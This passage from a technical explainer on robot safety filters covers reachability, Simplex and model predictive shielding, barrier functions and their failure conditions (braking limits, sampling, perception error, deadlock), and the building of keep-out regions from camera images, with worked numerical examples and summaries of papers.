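With a gain of 10 per second, the filter starts braking gently 0.58 metres from the wall. Since V is never negative inside the safe set, the filter never brakes harder than 2 metres per second squared, which the brakes can deliver.

For many systems, V does not have a continuous gradient everywhere. A robot heading straight for a round post can pass on either side, and the best command jumps from left to right as the robot crosses the centre line, where V has a kink. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* adds that V can be discontinuous when the look-ahead is infinite, and that discounting the distant future can fix this.

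### Why grids stop at about six dimensions

Computers usually solve for V on a grid that covers every combination of state-variable values. The wall robot has two variables, distance and speed, so 100 values of each give only 10,000 grid points. The tutorial's race car has five: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. Its grid of 122 × 82 × 72 × 13 × 17 has about 159 million points.

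A seven-jointed arm has 14 state variables, an angle and a speed for each joint. With only 20 values per variable, the grid would have about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ points, and storing one four-byte number per point would take more than six million terabytes. A finer grid also needs shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable. Halving the spacing in five dimensions therefore requires 32 times as many points and twice as many steps, or about 64 times the work. Hsu and colleagues and the tutorial both put the practical limit at six state variables.

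The result also applies to only one arrangement of obstacles. If someone moves a glass, the software has to solve the problem again, unless the state already includes the glass's position, which adds as many as three dimensions. *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (2026) presents a solver that runs on a graphics processor fast enough for real-time use.

Bansal and colleagues describe a method for systems that can be split into parts that share some variables. It computes exact reachable sets for the parts and then combines them, which made a ten-dimensional quadrotor model tractable. FaSTrack, another method in their overview, avoids analysing the whole planning problem by planning with a simple model and computing in advance how far the real vehicle could stray from the plan. The planner then stays at least that far from every obstacle.

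Neural networks can approximate V in higher dimensions, and some researchers compute it on learned representations of camera images. But Hsu and colleagues warn that filters based on such networks have no guarantees unless another check verifies the network's output while the robot runs.

### What a delay costs

So far the brakes have responded at once. Sensors, software and motors all take time, and the robot keeps moving during the delay. Or's stopping-distance formula includes this as the term v·τ. The wall robot's 0.4 metres already excludes the margin, so the condition for stopping in time is

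v·τ + v²/(2a) ≤ 0.4

A delay of 0.1 seconds adds 0.12 metres at 1.2 metres a second. The robot would need 0.48 metres, more than it has, and the highest safe speed falls to about 1.08 metres a second:

| Delay before braking | Distance to stop from 1.2 m/s | Highest safe speed with 0.4 m available |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 m | 1.26 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 0.48 m | 1.08 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.66 m | 0.86 m/s |
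| 0.4 s | 0.84 m | 0.70 m/s |

Or assumes a delay of 0.25 seconds for his warehouse robot. The 0.4-second row corresponds to a robot that executes eight commands at 20 Hz and can't interrupt them. A filter that checks only whole action chunks would have to limit the wall robot to little more than half the speed it could otherwise use.

The table assumes constant speed during the delay. If the policy instead accelerates the robot at 2 metres per second squared for those 0.1 seconds, the robot would reach 1.4 metres per second before it began to brake and would need a total of 0.62 metres to stop. A worst-case check therefore has to include the commands already on their way to the motors.

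### Keeping a way out

Engineers can avoid computing the largest safe set by using a smaller one, the set of states from which a particular backup controller can rescue the robot. The *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha developed in the 1990s, pairs an unverified complex controller with a simple one that engineers can verify. A decision module lets the complex controller run while the system is in a state from which the simple one could recover it, and switches to the simple one when the system is about to leave those states.

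According to Gao and colleagues, to make such a switch safe, engineers need to justify the recoverable region, leave enough time for delays in sensing and switching, and set a rule for returning control to the policy. If the policy gets control back when the robot is only just inside the region, it may steer the robot straight out again, and the robot will alternate between the two controllers.

*Model predictive shielding*, associated with the computer scientist Osbert Bastani, tests recoverability by simulation while the robot runs. As Hsu and colleagues describe it, the designer supplies a motion model, a backup controller and a *terminal set*, a small group of states in which the backup controller can keep the robot safe forever. For an arm or a wheeled robot among stationary objects, the terminal set can be all collision-free states at rest. In each control cycle, the filter does the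 following:

1. It predicts the state after one cycle of the nominal action.
2. From there, it simulates the backup controller for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the simulated robot reaches the terminal set without a failure, the filter sends the nominal action. Otherwise it sends the backup controller's command.

Suppose the wall robot is moving at 1.2 metres a second with 0.4 metres available, and the filter runs every 0.1 seconds. If the nominal action is to hold the speed, the robot will have 0.28 metres left at the next step but need 0.36 to stop, so the filter rejects the command and brakes. If the nominal action is to brake at 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot will be moving at 1.05 metres a second with 0.288 metres left and need 0.276 to stop, so the filter accepts the command.

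The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the filter has a verified route from the current state to the terminal set. If the nominal action passes the test, the simulation has verified a new route from the next state. If the action fails, the robot takes the first step of the old route, and the rest of that route still leads to the terminal set. Once the robot is in the terminal set, the backup controller can keep it there. So if a verified route exists in one cycle, one exists in the next. A robot that starts at rest in a safe position has a trivial route, which is to stay where it is. It therefore has a verified route in every later cycle and never enters a failure state.

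The argument holds no matter which policy issues the commands. The filter only has to keep the option of using the backup controller, which the robot may never need to use.

However, the simulation must be accurate. If there are disturbances, a single simulated route is not enough, and the filter has to compute the *forward reachable set*, which contains every state the robot might reach under the backup controller. On a floor that may slope two degrees either way, the wall robot could stop anywhere between 0.30 and 0.45 metres ahead, so the filter must reject the command unless this whole range is clear. Bastani and Li's statistical version instead simulates random disturbances and gives a probabilistic guarantee. Its backup controller is trained by reinforcement learning.

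The same reasoning applies to areas the robot can't yet see. Hsu and colleagues prove that a robot exploring an unmapped building is safe if its filter rejects any command that would leave it unable to stop within space its sensors have already confirmed as free. The proof assumes that the building is static and that the sensors never report occupied space as free, so it wouldn't cover Or's warehouse robot.

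Stopping isn't a safe backup for every machine. A drone that switches off its motors falls, and the tutorial's race car has to stay above 0.1 metres a second. Its backup controller slows it almost to this minimum while steering it away from the edge of the track. A robot arm that stops abruptly can swing its elbow away from the planned path, so designers may prefer to brake it along that path.

### Searching for a better way out

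Model predictive shielding rejects any command from which its one backup controller can't recover, even if another manoeuvre would work. *Predictive safety filters*, which Wabersich and Zeilinger developed, search for a route in every cycle. The filter plans a sequence of H commands, u₀ to u_{H−1}, by solving

minimise ‖u₀ − u_nom‖², subject to: every predicted state avoids failure, and the last one is in the terminal set

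The robot executes only u₀, and the filter plans again in the next cycle. If the nominal action can begin a safe route, u₀ equals the nominal action. Otherwise, u₀ is the command closest to the nominal action among those that can begin a safe route.

The difference matters when a robot can steer. Suppose a robot moving at 1.2 metres a second is 0.3 metres from a narrow post and needs to move five centimetres sideways to get past. If it can accelerate at the same 2 metres per second squared in any direction, it needs 0.36 metres to stop, so it can't stop in time. But it can move five centimetres sideways in about 0.22 seconds, while travelling only 0.27 metres forwards. If there is space to stop beyond the post, a predictive filter can accept this state. A shield whose only backup is braking would have made the robot slow down earlier.

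To deal with disturbances, the filter surrounds its planned route with a *tube* wide enough to contain every possible deviation, and it enlarges the obstacles and shrinks the terminal set to match. If the solver finds no solution in a given cycle, the robot follows the last successful plan, and the same induction applies. Wabersich and co-authors first proved this for linear systems. For nonlinear systems, Hsu and colleagues cite extensions based on sampling and statistical bounds. They warn that the optimisation can need a lot of computing power on complex robots.

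*Backup barrier functions* combine a fixed backup controller with the smooth corrections of a barrier filter. The function h is the smaller of two values, the least clearance along the simulated backup route and how far inside the terminal set that route ends. The filter solves a quadratic program that keeps the future points on the route safe. To do this, it calculates how a small change in the current state would move each point. *Applied Safety Critical Control*, a Caltech thesis, shows that the designer only needs to simulate the robot under the backup controller for a limited time. It also examines how a better backup controller makes the filter less conservative.

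### Reachable sets from recorded data

All of these methods need a model of how the robot moves. Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues (2025), in *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis*, replaced that model with recordings. OpenAI's GPT-4o drove their small wheeled robots directly. The prompt contained the robot's position, heading, laser-scanner readings and distance to the target, and GPT-4o replied with forward and turning speeds for the next three to five steps.

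Before the tests, the researchers recorded 600 time steps of commands and noisy measurements in an empty environment. For each command in a new plan, their software computes the next reachable set as follows:

1. It fits a linear model to the recordings by least squares, centred on the current state and planned command.
2. It finds the largest errors that this model makes on the recordings, and turns them into a safety allowance in each dimension.
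3. It adds an allowance for situations between the recorded ones, based on how far apart they are and how sharply the robot's behaviour can change.
4. It applies the linear model to all the states the robot might currently be in, and enlarges the result by both allowances and the assumed noise.

The software stores each set as a *zonotope*, which is a centre plus a list of vectors, each scaled by any number between −1 and 1. To add two zonotopes, a computer adds their centres and joins their lists, which takes little computation even in many dimensions. But the sets grow with every step. If the allowances and noise added two centimetres a step, a position initially known to within one centimetre would be known only to within three centimetres after one step and seven after three.

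If a reachable set overlaps an obstacle, the software computes a change to the commands that would move the set away, applies it and checks again. If it can't find a safe plan within one time step, the robot continues with its previous safe plan, which ends in a stop. The safety proof is the same induction as for model predictive shielding.

The theorem requires the noise at every step to lie within a known, bounded set. Measurement errors and wheel slip have no obvious upper limit, and a wheel could slip further in use than it did in the 600 recorded steps. Hafez and colleagues also use these recordings to estimate the limit on how sharply the robot's behaviour can change, but the recordings could miss the sharpest change. Their description of the state includes position and heading but not speed, so the noise bound has to cover any effect of momentum. The theorem also assumes that obstacles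 are stationary and that the robot senses them instantly.

The filter was tested on a simulated TurtleBot3, a small two-wheeled robot, with three or five obstacles and plans of three, five or ten steps. The paper reports no collisions in any of the six combinations but doesn't give the number of runs, so the collision rate can't be usefully estimated. A check took 0.04 seconds with three obstacles and a three-step plan, and 0.22 seconds with five obstacles and a ten-step plan. This was fast enough to keep up with GPT-4o, which could supply at most about 1.5 plans a second.

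The reachability analysis allowed only low speeds, up to 0.1 metres a second for the first step of a plan and 0.5 for later steps. If the robot executed only the first command before replanning, as the published algorithm specifies, it never exceeded 0.1 metres a second. A robot with the wall robot's brakes would stop from that speed in less than three millimetres.

The researchers also tried GPT-4o with a filter that looks only one step ahead. That filter needed a 0.5-metre margin around obstacles, compared with 0.1 metres for their own method, and still allowed some collisions. In a physical trial of their method, a small model car called a JetRacer reached its target without hitting any of several obstacles. Ten motion-capture cameras supplied the car's position, so the trial did not test whether the method copes with errors from onboard sensors. The researchers don't report the number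 of runs for this trial either.

The filter could not make up for poor planning. GPT-4o's performance varied with the wording of the prompt, and some wordings made it fail completely. The researchers had to specify a minimum speed in the prompt because the model might otherwise keep the robot still.

### Choosing between the methods

Hsu and colleagues prove one theorem that covers all these filters. It requires a monitor that approves a command only if the backup controller could keep the robot safe afterwards. It also requires the filter to send an approved command whenever the monitor would approve the backup controller's own command. If the monitor would approve the backup controller's command at the start, the robot stays safe whatever the policy does.

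The theorem also applies to barrier functions, although their designers never write down a backup controller. The implied backup controller issues the command that makes h rise fastest. For a filter that runs in discrete cycles, the theorem also requires a barrier gain below one divided by the cycle time, which is 20 per second at 20 Hz. A higher gain could let h fall from positive to negative in a single cycle.

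The methods differ in what they need and where they are cautious:

| Method | What the designer supplies | Main computation | What restricts the robot unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | Motion model and a valid h | A quadratic program in each cycle | The choice of h and gain |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Motion model, command limits and disturbance limits | A grid solved in advance | Disturbance limits that are too wide |
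| Simplex | Verified backup controller and its recoverable region | The region, worked out in advance | A weak backup controller |
| Model predictive shielding | Motion model, backup controller and terminal set | A simulation in each cycle | A weak backup controller or a short look-ahead |
| Predictive safety filter | Motion model, terminal set and disturbance limits | A trajectory optimisation in each cycle | A wide tube or a short look-ahead |
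| Data-driven reachability | Recorded motion and noise limits | Reachable sets for each plan | Sets that grow at every step |

A valid barrier function often has a safe set smaller than the largest possible one, but an invalid function's set can be too large. The tutorial's high-order barrier for its race car, with a gain of 2 per second, had a "safe" set that included many states from which the car could not stay on the track. That construction ignores limits on acceleration and turning, which Hamilton-Jacobi reachability includes in the calculation.

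Worst-case reasoning is harder to use around people. If a hand can approach at one metre a second, it can travel 0.6 metres while the wall robot stops from 1.2 metres a second, so the robot needs 0.96 metres of clearance instead of 0.36. The hand could still touch the robot after it stops. If any contact counts as failure, no state of an arm bolted to a table is safe against a person determined to reach it. The designer has to define failure differently, for instance as contact while the arm is moving.

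Roboticists call the milder form of this the *freezing robot problem*, in which a robot that plans for the worst from everyone around it barely moves. Hsu and colleagues describe filters that narrow the assumed range of human behaviour as they observe people. These filters let the robot do more, but they usually guarantee safety for all time only if people behave as assumed.

*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* bases its advice mainly on the number of state variables and whether the designer has equations for the motion. When there are few variables and the equations are known, it recommends grid-based reachability for the largest safe set, or a hand-built barrier function for speed. For larger systems it recommends learned methods, including reinforcement learning when the robot is available only as a black box. *A Scalable Safety Critical Control Framework for Nonlinear Systems*,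 another Caltech work, describes the same dilemma between methods that compute safe sets, which scale badly, and online predictive control, which takes a lot of computation to run.

A seven-jointed arm has too many joints for its reachable sets to be computed on an ordinary grid, and optimising its whole trajectory 100 times a second among many obstacles takes a lot of computation. Barrier filters such as that of Wilkinson and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that the arm moves exactly as commanded, and so can stop in no distance. If the arm actually brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it needs one centimetre to stop from 0.2 metres per second and 36 centimetres from 1.2 metres per second.

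## Conditions under which the proofs stop holding

### Braking limits

The proof for a filter that corrects velocity commands holds only if the robot reaches each commanded velocity at once. If the wall robot has a barrier gain of 10 per second, the value in Agarwal's filter, and the policy commands a steady 1.2 metres a second, the filter permits this speed until h is 0.12 metres. Braking at 2 metres per second squared, the robot needs 0.36 metres to stop, so it enters the margin at 0.98 metres a second and hits the wall at about 0.75 metres a second.

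To follow the falling speed limit, the robot has to decelerate at α times its speed, so with a gain of α = 10 these brakes are adequate only up to 0.2 metres a second. *Safety-Critical Kinematic Control of Robotic Systems* (2020) describes the same weakness in a velocity-based barrier for a six-jointed arm. The barrier doesn't account for the arm's dynamics or how well it tracks commands, so safety depends on the choice of gain.

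Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) formalized this dependence as a theorem in *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*. If the low-level controller shrinks the gap between actual and commanded velocity exponentially, at a rate λ greater than α, the robot stays safe, provided it starts with enough clearance for its initial velocity error. In the simplest case, the required clearance is that error divided by λ − α.

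If the wall robot is moving at 1.2 metres a second with h at 0.4 metres, α at 2 per second and λ at 5 per second, the filter allows 0.8 metres a second. The error is therefore 0.4 metres a second, and the robot needs 0.13 metres of clearance, a third of what it has. But tracking at this rate would initially require braking at 4.4 metres per second squared, more than twice what the brakes can deliver, so the tracking assumption still depends on the braking limit.

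In a simulation by Molnar and co-authors, a robot had to steer past two obstacles. It avoided both with gains of 0.1 and 0.2 per second, but not with 0.5 or 1. The tracking controller corrected velocity errors with a gain K of 1 per second and made no allowance for changes in the target velocity, so it didn't quite meet the theorem's assumption. For a head-on approach under such a controller, h obeys the equation of a damped spring:

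d²h/dt² + K·dh/dt + K·α·h = 0

The solution overshoots zero whenever α is more than a quarter of K, here 0.25 per second, which fits the simulation.

Molnar and colleagues suggest raising the gain gradually from zero. A low gain keeps the robot further from obstacles than it needs to be, and the designer often doesn't know λ, the rate at which the error shrinks. In *Towards Data-Driven Model-Free Safety-Critical Control*, Shen, Kim and Sloth (2025) estimate λ from recorded motion with a neural network and test the method on a UR5e arm. Their guarantee is only probabilistic, because the recordings can't show that the error always shrinks at the estimated rate.

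The more thorough repair is to shrink the safe set. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) gives an example in which limited commands can't keep a system inside its safe set, and looks for an *inner safe set* in which those commands can keep it. In *Braking within Barriers*, Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar (2025) call the designer's original choice a "constraint set" and use a backup barrier function to keep the robot in a smaller set. They point out that earlier designs of this kind relied on physical intuition and didn't necessarily verify that the backup controller could keep the robot in its terminal set.

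One method uses an ellipsoidal terminal set that is provably invariant for a simplified linear system. The set is small enough that the backup controller never reaches the motors' limits inside it, so the method needs an operating point where the motors have force to spare. The filter also usually checks the predicted route at a finite number of instants, which can weaken the guarantee between them.

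### Commands held between updates

The barrier theorem assumes that the command changes continuously with the state. A computer instead holds each command for a time T. If the wall robot drives at its speed limit α·h for that long, its remaining clearance is

h·(1 − α·T)

With a gain of 10 and T at 0.15 seconds, the value of h at the end of the interval is −0.5 times its starting value. A robot that starts with h at 0.12 metres ends 6 centimetres inside the margin, even with perfect brakes.

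Agarwal's filter updates every 50 milliseconds, so h would halve at each step and stay positive. But a policy call in that system takes about 177 milliseconds and stalls the control loop if the software waits for the result. A robot that held its last velocity during the stall would overshoot.

Keeping α·T below 1 is enough for a flat wall or a round obstacle, but not for every shape. Suppose a robot has to stay inside a round enclosure with a radius of 1 metre, and is at the edge, moving parallel to it at 1.2 metres a second. Then dh/dt is zero, so the command passes at any gain. If the robot holds that velocity for 0.1 seconds, it travels in a straight line and ends up 7 millimetres outside.

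*Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems* (Breeden, Garg and Panagou, 2021) compares several safety margins that account for motion between controller updates. Older methods bound how far the state can move in one time step and how much the barrier condition can change over that distance. The best of the new methods bounds the second derivative of the barrier function h, so the space it needs shrinks with the square of the time step. For the enclosure, it needs about 7 millimetres with a time step of 0.1 seconds and 0.07 millimetres with a time step of 0.01 seconds.

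The choice of margin matters a great deal. The researchers calculated how close each method would let a simulated wheeled robot come to an obstacle with a radius of 10 units:

| Time step (seconds) | Earlier published margin | Same approach with tighter bounds | Margin from the second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 × 10⁴² | 0.54 | 0.013 |
| 0.01 | 420 | 0.054 | 0.00013 |
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.0054 | 0.0000013 |

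All three margins guarantee safety, but the first is useless at the longer time steps. When Breeden and colleagues tested the robot in a corridor 0.3 units wide with a time step of 0.1 seconds, it got through only with margins based on the second derivative and stopped with the other methods.

Other fixes accept a small violation or account in advance for commands being held between updates. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the robot stays within a slightly expanded safe set if the errors from holding commands are small enough. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) predicts the robot's motion under a backup controller that also updates at fixed intervals.

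### Errors in measured positions

A filter calculates h from an estimate of the robot's surroundings. If a camera overestimates the distance to the wall by 15 centimetres, the calculated h is still positive when the wall robot touches the wall. The robot hits it at 0.1 metres a second with a gain of 2, and at 0.5 metres a second with a gain of 10.

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add an allowance for such errors to the barrier condition. If x̂ is the estimated state and ε the largest possible error, the command has to satisfy

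∇h·f(x̂) + ∇h·g(x̂)·u − ε·(L₁ + L₂·‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

The constants L₁ and L₂ limit how quickly the terms of the condition can change between states. For the wall robot, L₁ equals the gain and L₂ is zero, so the condition reduces to v ≤ α·(h − ε), where h is calculated from the estimate. With a gain of 2, an estimated h of 0.4 metres and errors of up to 0.15 metres, the speed limit falls from 0.8 to 0.5 metres a second.

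Near a round obstacle, L₂ is positive because an error in position also changes the direction that leads away from the obstacle. Larger commands then need a larger allowance, so the quadratic program becomes a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder to solve but can still be solved efficiently.

When measurements contain errors, the robot must keep further from unsafe states for the guarantee to hold. If the errors are large enough, no command is permitted in some states, so a barrier function that is valid with exact measurements may stop being valid.

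Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. Software trained on 800 labelled images estimated its position and tilt from a virtual camera. The Segway left its safe set with an ordinary barrier filter but stayed inside with the robust filter, which was designed for errors of up to 0.2. They published one run with each filter. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, so the Segway stayed safe even though the error slightly exceeded the assumed limit. The researchers also estimated the constants in the condition from a grid of sample points, which can miss the steepest change.

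The bound ε has to cover every error, but Dean and colleagues observe that analyses of machine-learning systems more often concern the average error. No useful bound exists for an object that the camera misses altogether, and Wilkinson and colleagues give unseen obstacles as one reason their arm still collides in simulation.

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, measured how much safety can depend on such a bound. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car had to follow another vehicle and stay in its lane. Three road shapes, six weather settings and three controllers made 54 scenarios. With exact positions from the simulator, the car finished all 54 safely. With estimates from two neural networks, one for the vehicle ahead and one for the lane, it collided or left its lane in all 45 scenarios outside clear weather. The researchers had chosen the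 other five weather settings to be extreme, so the result doesn't indicate how often such a car would fail in ordinary weather.

They then added a correction that changes the position estimate but not the controller. Another network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of true and estimated positions, generates a set of states that could have produced the current estimate. The car acts as if it were in the riskiest of these states. If the set always contains the true state, a theorem guarantees that the car stays safe.

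The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe, and the car took only 2.8% longer on average than with exact positions. According to the logs, the true state had fallen outside the set in the 12 remaining failures. On separate test data the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so the assumption probably also failed at moments in some of the successful runs. Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although all three drove the same roads in the same weather.

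### Disturbances and model errors

Even with exact position data, a robot can move differently from its model. Suppose a sloping floor adds 0.1 metres a second to the wall robot's forward speed. At a commanded speed of α·h, its limit, the robot approaches the wall at α·h + 0.1 and stops only when h = −0.1/α. With a gain of α = 2, it stops 5 centimetres inside the margin.

*Input-to-state safety* is the formal version of this result. Molnar and colleagues define it to mean that the robot stays within an enlarged safe set whose size depends on the largest disturbance. They use it to cover imperfect tracking, time delays and modelling errors. The guarantee is useful if the designer knows how large the disturbance can be and has left enough room around the obstacles to allow for it.

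A *robust barrier function* instead subtracts the worst disturbance from the speed limit, which becomes α·h − 0.1. The wall robot then never enters its margin. On a level floor, though, it stops 5 centimetres short of the edge of the safe set and could no longer reach an object there. According to Dean and colleagues, earlier robust barriers of this kind also assume that the designer knows exactly how commands affect the robot.

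A higher gain α reduces the effect of a steady push, which falls to 1 centimetre at a gain of 10. But braking limits and long update intervals both require a lower gain, so a designer can't solve all three problems by adjusting α.

Filters for VLA models also predict motion from assumptions that can fail. Agarwal's filter uses the gripper's commanded motion to predict how the forearm will move, assuming that the joints move as little as possible. But the simulated arm has more joints than it needs to place the gripper, so its controller may choose a different combination of joint movements. Wilkinson and colleagues assume that an object stays fixed in the gripper once grasped, so their proof doesn't cover an object that slips. They also found that contact can invalidate their model of the arm, because the simulated arm stops tracking its commanded velocities once it touches something. The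 tracking error can then push the arm further in.

### When no command satisfies the constraints

Each of these repairs tightens the constraints, and together they can rule out every command. Wilkinson and colleagues found two further causes of this problem on their physical arm. An obstacle can approach so fast that the arm would have to exceed its own speed limits to avoid it. Sensor noise can also cause part of the arm to be detected as an obstacle, so that the program has no solution or the arm moves to avoid itself. To prevent this, they discard sensor readings near the arm's surface, with an extra 2 centimetres for calibration and depth errors. Discarding these readings is harmless only if no real obstacle starts within that distance.

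When no command satisfies every constraint, the software still has to send one to the motors. The robot in the earlier example has to retreat left from an approaching obstacle at 0.3 metres a second, but a fixed obstacle limits it to 0.2. If it stops, it misses the required retreat speed by 0.3 metres a second. If the filter relaxes both constraints equally, the robot retreats at 0.25 and breaks each of them by 0.05. If the filter passes on a nominal action of 0.5 metres a second to the right, the robot drives into the approaching obstacle and misses the requirement by 0.8.

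Relaxing the constraints gives the smallest violation here, but equal penalties are wrong if the approaching obstacle is a person's hand and the fixed one is a cardboard box. In that case, the designer should penalise violations involving the hand much more heavily and let the robot bump the box. Stopping is easier to verify, and at least the robot adds no speed of its own to a collision. Passing the nominal action through, as Agarwal's implementation does, has few advantages.

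It's better to avoid such states. Rabiee and Hoagg (2023), in *Composition of Control Barrier Functions With Differing Relative Degrees for Safety*, merge several barriers into one with a *soft minimum*, a smooth function that is always slightly below the smallest of its inputs. They also let the command change only gradually, which turns limits on the command into limits on the state, and merge those limits into the same barrier. The resulting optimisation always has a solution, as they demonstrated in an example with a wheeled robot.

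The smoothing has a cost. For two clearances h₁ and h₂, the usual soft minimum is

−(1/ρ)·ln(e^(−ρ·h₁) + e^(−ρ·h₂))

where ρ sets how closely it follows the true minimum. If both clearances are 10 centimetres and ρ is 10 per metre, the robot behaves as if it had only 3 centimetres. Raising ρ to 50 gives 8.6 centimetres, but the function then changes more abruptly where one obstacle takes over from the other as the nearest.

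### Deadlock

Even a filter that always finds a permitted command can stall the robot in front of an obstacle. When the robot stands still, dh/dt is zero, so the barrier condition can hold it back only where h is zero. The robot therefore stalls at the edge of the safe set, at a point where the nominal action pushes straight towards the obstacle. Control theorists call such a point an *undesired equilibrium*. The gain affects how quickly the robot reaches this point, but not where the point is.

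Whether the robot stays stuck depends on the obstacle's shape. A velocity-controlled robot whose nominal action always points straight at its goal stalls at a round post only if it arrives exactly on the line through the post's centre and the goal. Otherwise it slides round the post with increasing speed. For example, with a keep-out radius of 0.5 metres, a goal 2 metres beyond the post's centre and a nominal speed of 0.5 metres a second for each metre to the goal, a robot that arrives 1 centimetre off the line slides 40 centimetres sideways in about two seconds.

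A flat panel in place of the post traps the robot. Sliding sideways in either direction takes it further from the goal, so the nominal action pulls it back to the point nearest the goal. The same happens with any curved face that is flatter than a circle centred on the goal.

*Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for undesired equilibria, then analyses linear systems with two state variables and an elliptical obstacle. If the system is underactuated, meaning it has fewer independent commands than directions of motion, the filter always adds exactly one undesired equilibrium. It is a saddle point, which attracts the system along one curve and repels it everywhere else, so almost every starting point still leads to the goal. If the system has a full set of commands,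 stability depends on the nominal controller.

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) also studies unbounded trajectories and limit cycles, in which the system repeats the same loop forever. It cites work by Reis and co-authors on asymptotically stable equilibria, which, like the flat panel, draw in the system from all nearby states.

A VLA model doesn't follow a fixed formula, so these results don't transfer directly. It may vary its commands enough to escape a deadlock, or it may keep producing the same motion from nearly the same images. Agarwal notes that the policy can't observe the filter's corrections within the current action chunk, which limits its ability to recover. In tests with stationary hazards, filtering raised the share of episodes that were collision-free but unfinished from 1.50% to 21.94%. These episodes aren't separated by cause, so the share due to deadlock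 is unknown.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe failures of this type in which their policy directed the arm to pick up an object that the filter wouldn't let it touch. In other cases, the arm was carrying something and needed a longer detour than the policy's short plans could provide. They suggest combining the policy with model predictive control, which could search for such a detour.

### When stopping is unsafe

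Many filters stop the robot as a fallback, which assumes that it is safe both while stopping and once at rest. Gacsi and colleagues study a car that can be unsafe while stopping. If the wheels on one side are on dry road and those on the other side are on ice, full braking turns the car and can make it spin. Braking equally on both sides prevents the spin, but limits the braking force on each side to what the ice allows. If full braking slowed the car at 5 metres per second squared and equal braking at 2, the stopping distance from 20 metres per second would increase from 40 metres to 100.

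The controller allows some rotation and sideways slip, within fixed bounds, and brakes as hard as those bounds permit. In simulation, the car stopped within a short distance without spinning. The method requires the driver to steer slowly, and the researchers didn't test it on a real car.

A robot that has to balance cannot stop safely by freezing. The Segway of Dean and co-authors has a safe set defined by its tilt and rate of tilt, and when it leans forwards it has to drive its wheels forwards to stay upright. A walking humanoid has to place a foot ahead of its body. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the ground and moving at 1 metre a second, the standard pendulum model puts that foot about 30 centimetres in front. If an emergency stop locks the legs before the foot lands, the robot falls, possibly onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The humanoid's backup controller therefore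 has to complete the step and reach a stable stance, and the filter has to keep enough floor clear for it to do so.

An arm bolted to a table won't fall over when it brakes, but its load may tip or spill. If the arm is carrying a cup of water and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the water's surface tilts by about 11 degrees. In a cup 8 centimetres wide, the water rises 8 millimetres at the front, and more if it sloshes. Braking at half that rate halves the rise but doubles the distance the arm needs to stop from 1.2 metres per second, from 0.36 to 0.72 metres.

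## Building keep-out regions from camera images

A barrier function needs the robot's clearance from each obstacle and the direction in which that clearance grows. A VLA model works from camera images, which give neither directly, so the filter's designer must add software that converts images into a *keep-out region*, the volume around an obstacle that the robot may not enter.

This software also has to determine which objects are obstacles. If it puts a keep-out region around everything on the table, the robot can't reach the bowl it was told to pick up. If it exempts the wrong object, the filter lets the arm knock that object over.

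### From an image to an ellipsoid

AEGIS, the filter that Hu and colleagues built at Tsinghua, guards against a single obstacle. It finds the obstacle as follows:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and an image from an external camera. Its prompt asks for the one object that is most critical to avoid, by colour and type, such as "red milk carton".
2. GroundingDINO, a detector that finds objects from a written description, draws boxes around possible matches. AEGIS keeps the box with the highest confidence score.
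3. Depth measurements turn each pixel in the box into a point in space. A second depth sensor, behind the scene, adds points from the far side of the object.
4. The software removes points outside the workspace, then the 20% farthest from the centre of the points, and keeps the largest remaining cluster.
5. It fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses this cluster.

An ellipsoid takes only nine numbers to describe, but it fits boxes poorly. The smallest ellipsoid that encloses a 7 by 7 by 20 centimetre carton reaches 7 centimetres above the top and 2.6 centimetres beyond the middle of each side, so the gripper has to avoid that empty space too.

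Step 4 can cause the opposite error. Depth sensors produce stray points, so some trimming is necessary, but the farthest points may belong to the obstacle. If the points are spread evenly over the side of a slim cylindrical bottle 20 centimetres tall, trimming a fifth of them removes the top and bottom 2 centimetres. The ellipsoid around the rest no longer contains the bottle's upper rim.

The AEGIS theorem holds only if the ellipsoid contains the whole obstacle, and trimming alone can leave part of the obstacle outside. Robots using AEGIS still collide with obstacles in simulation, which Hu and colleagues attribute mainly to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions and overly aggressive trimming. Other collisions involve parts of the arm that AEGIS doesn't guard.

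### A plane between two ellipsoids

The distance between two ellipsoids generally has no simple formula. Funada, Nishimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Collision Avoidance for Ellipsoidal Rigid Bodies with Control Barrier Functions*, measure the distance from a plane instead. The plane touches one ellipsoid, here the gripper's. If the obstacle's ellipsoid lies entirely on the far side of the plane, the two can't overlap. The barrier function is

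h(n) = n·(c_obs − c_grip) − r_grip(n) − r_obs(n)

Here n is the unit vector perpendicular to the plane, pointing away from the gripper. The centres of the two ellipsoids are c_grip and c_obs, and r(n) is how far each ellipsoid extends from its centre in the direction n.

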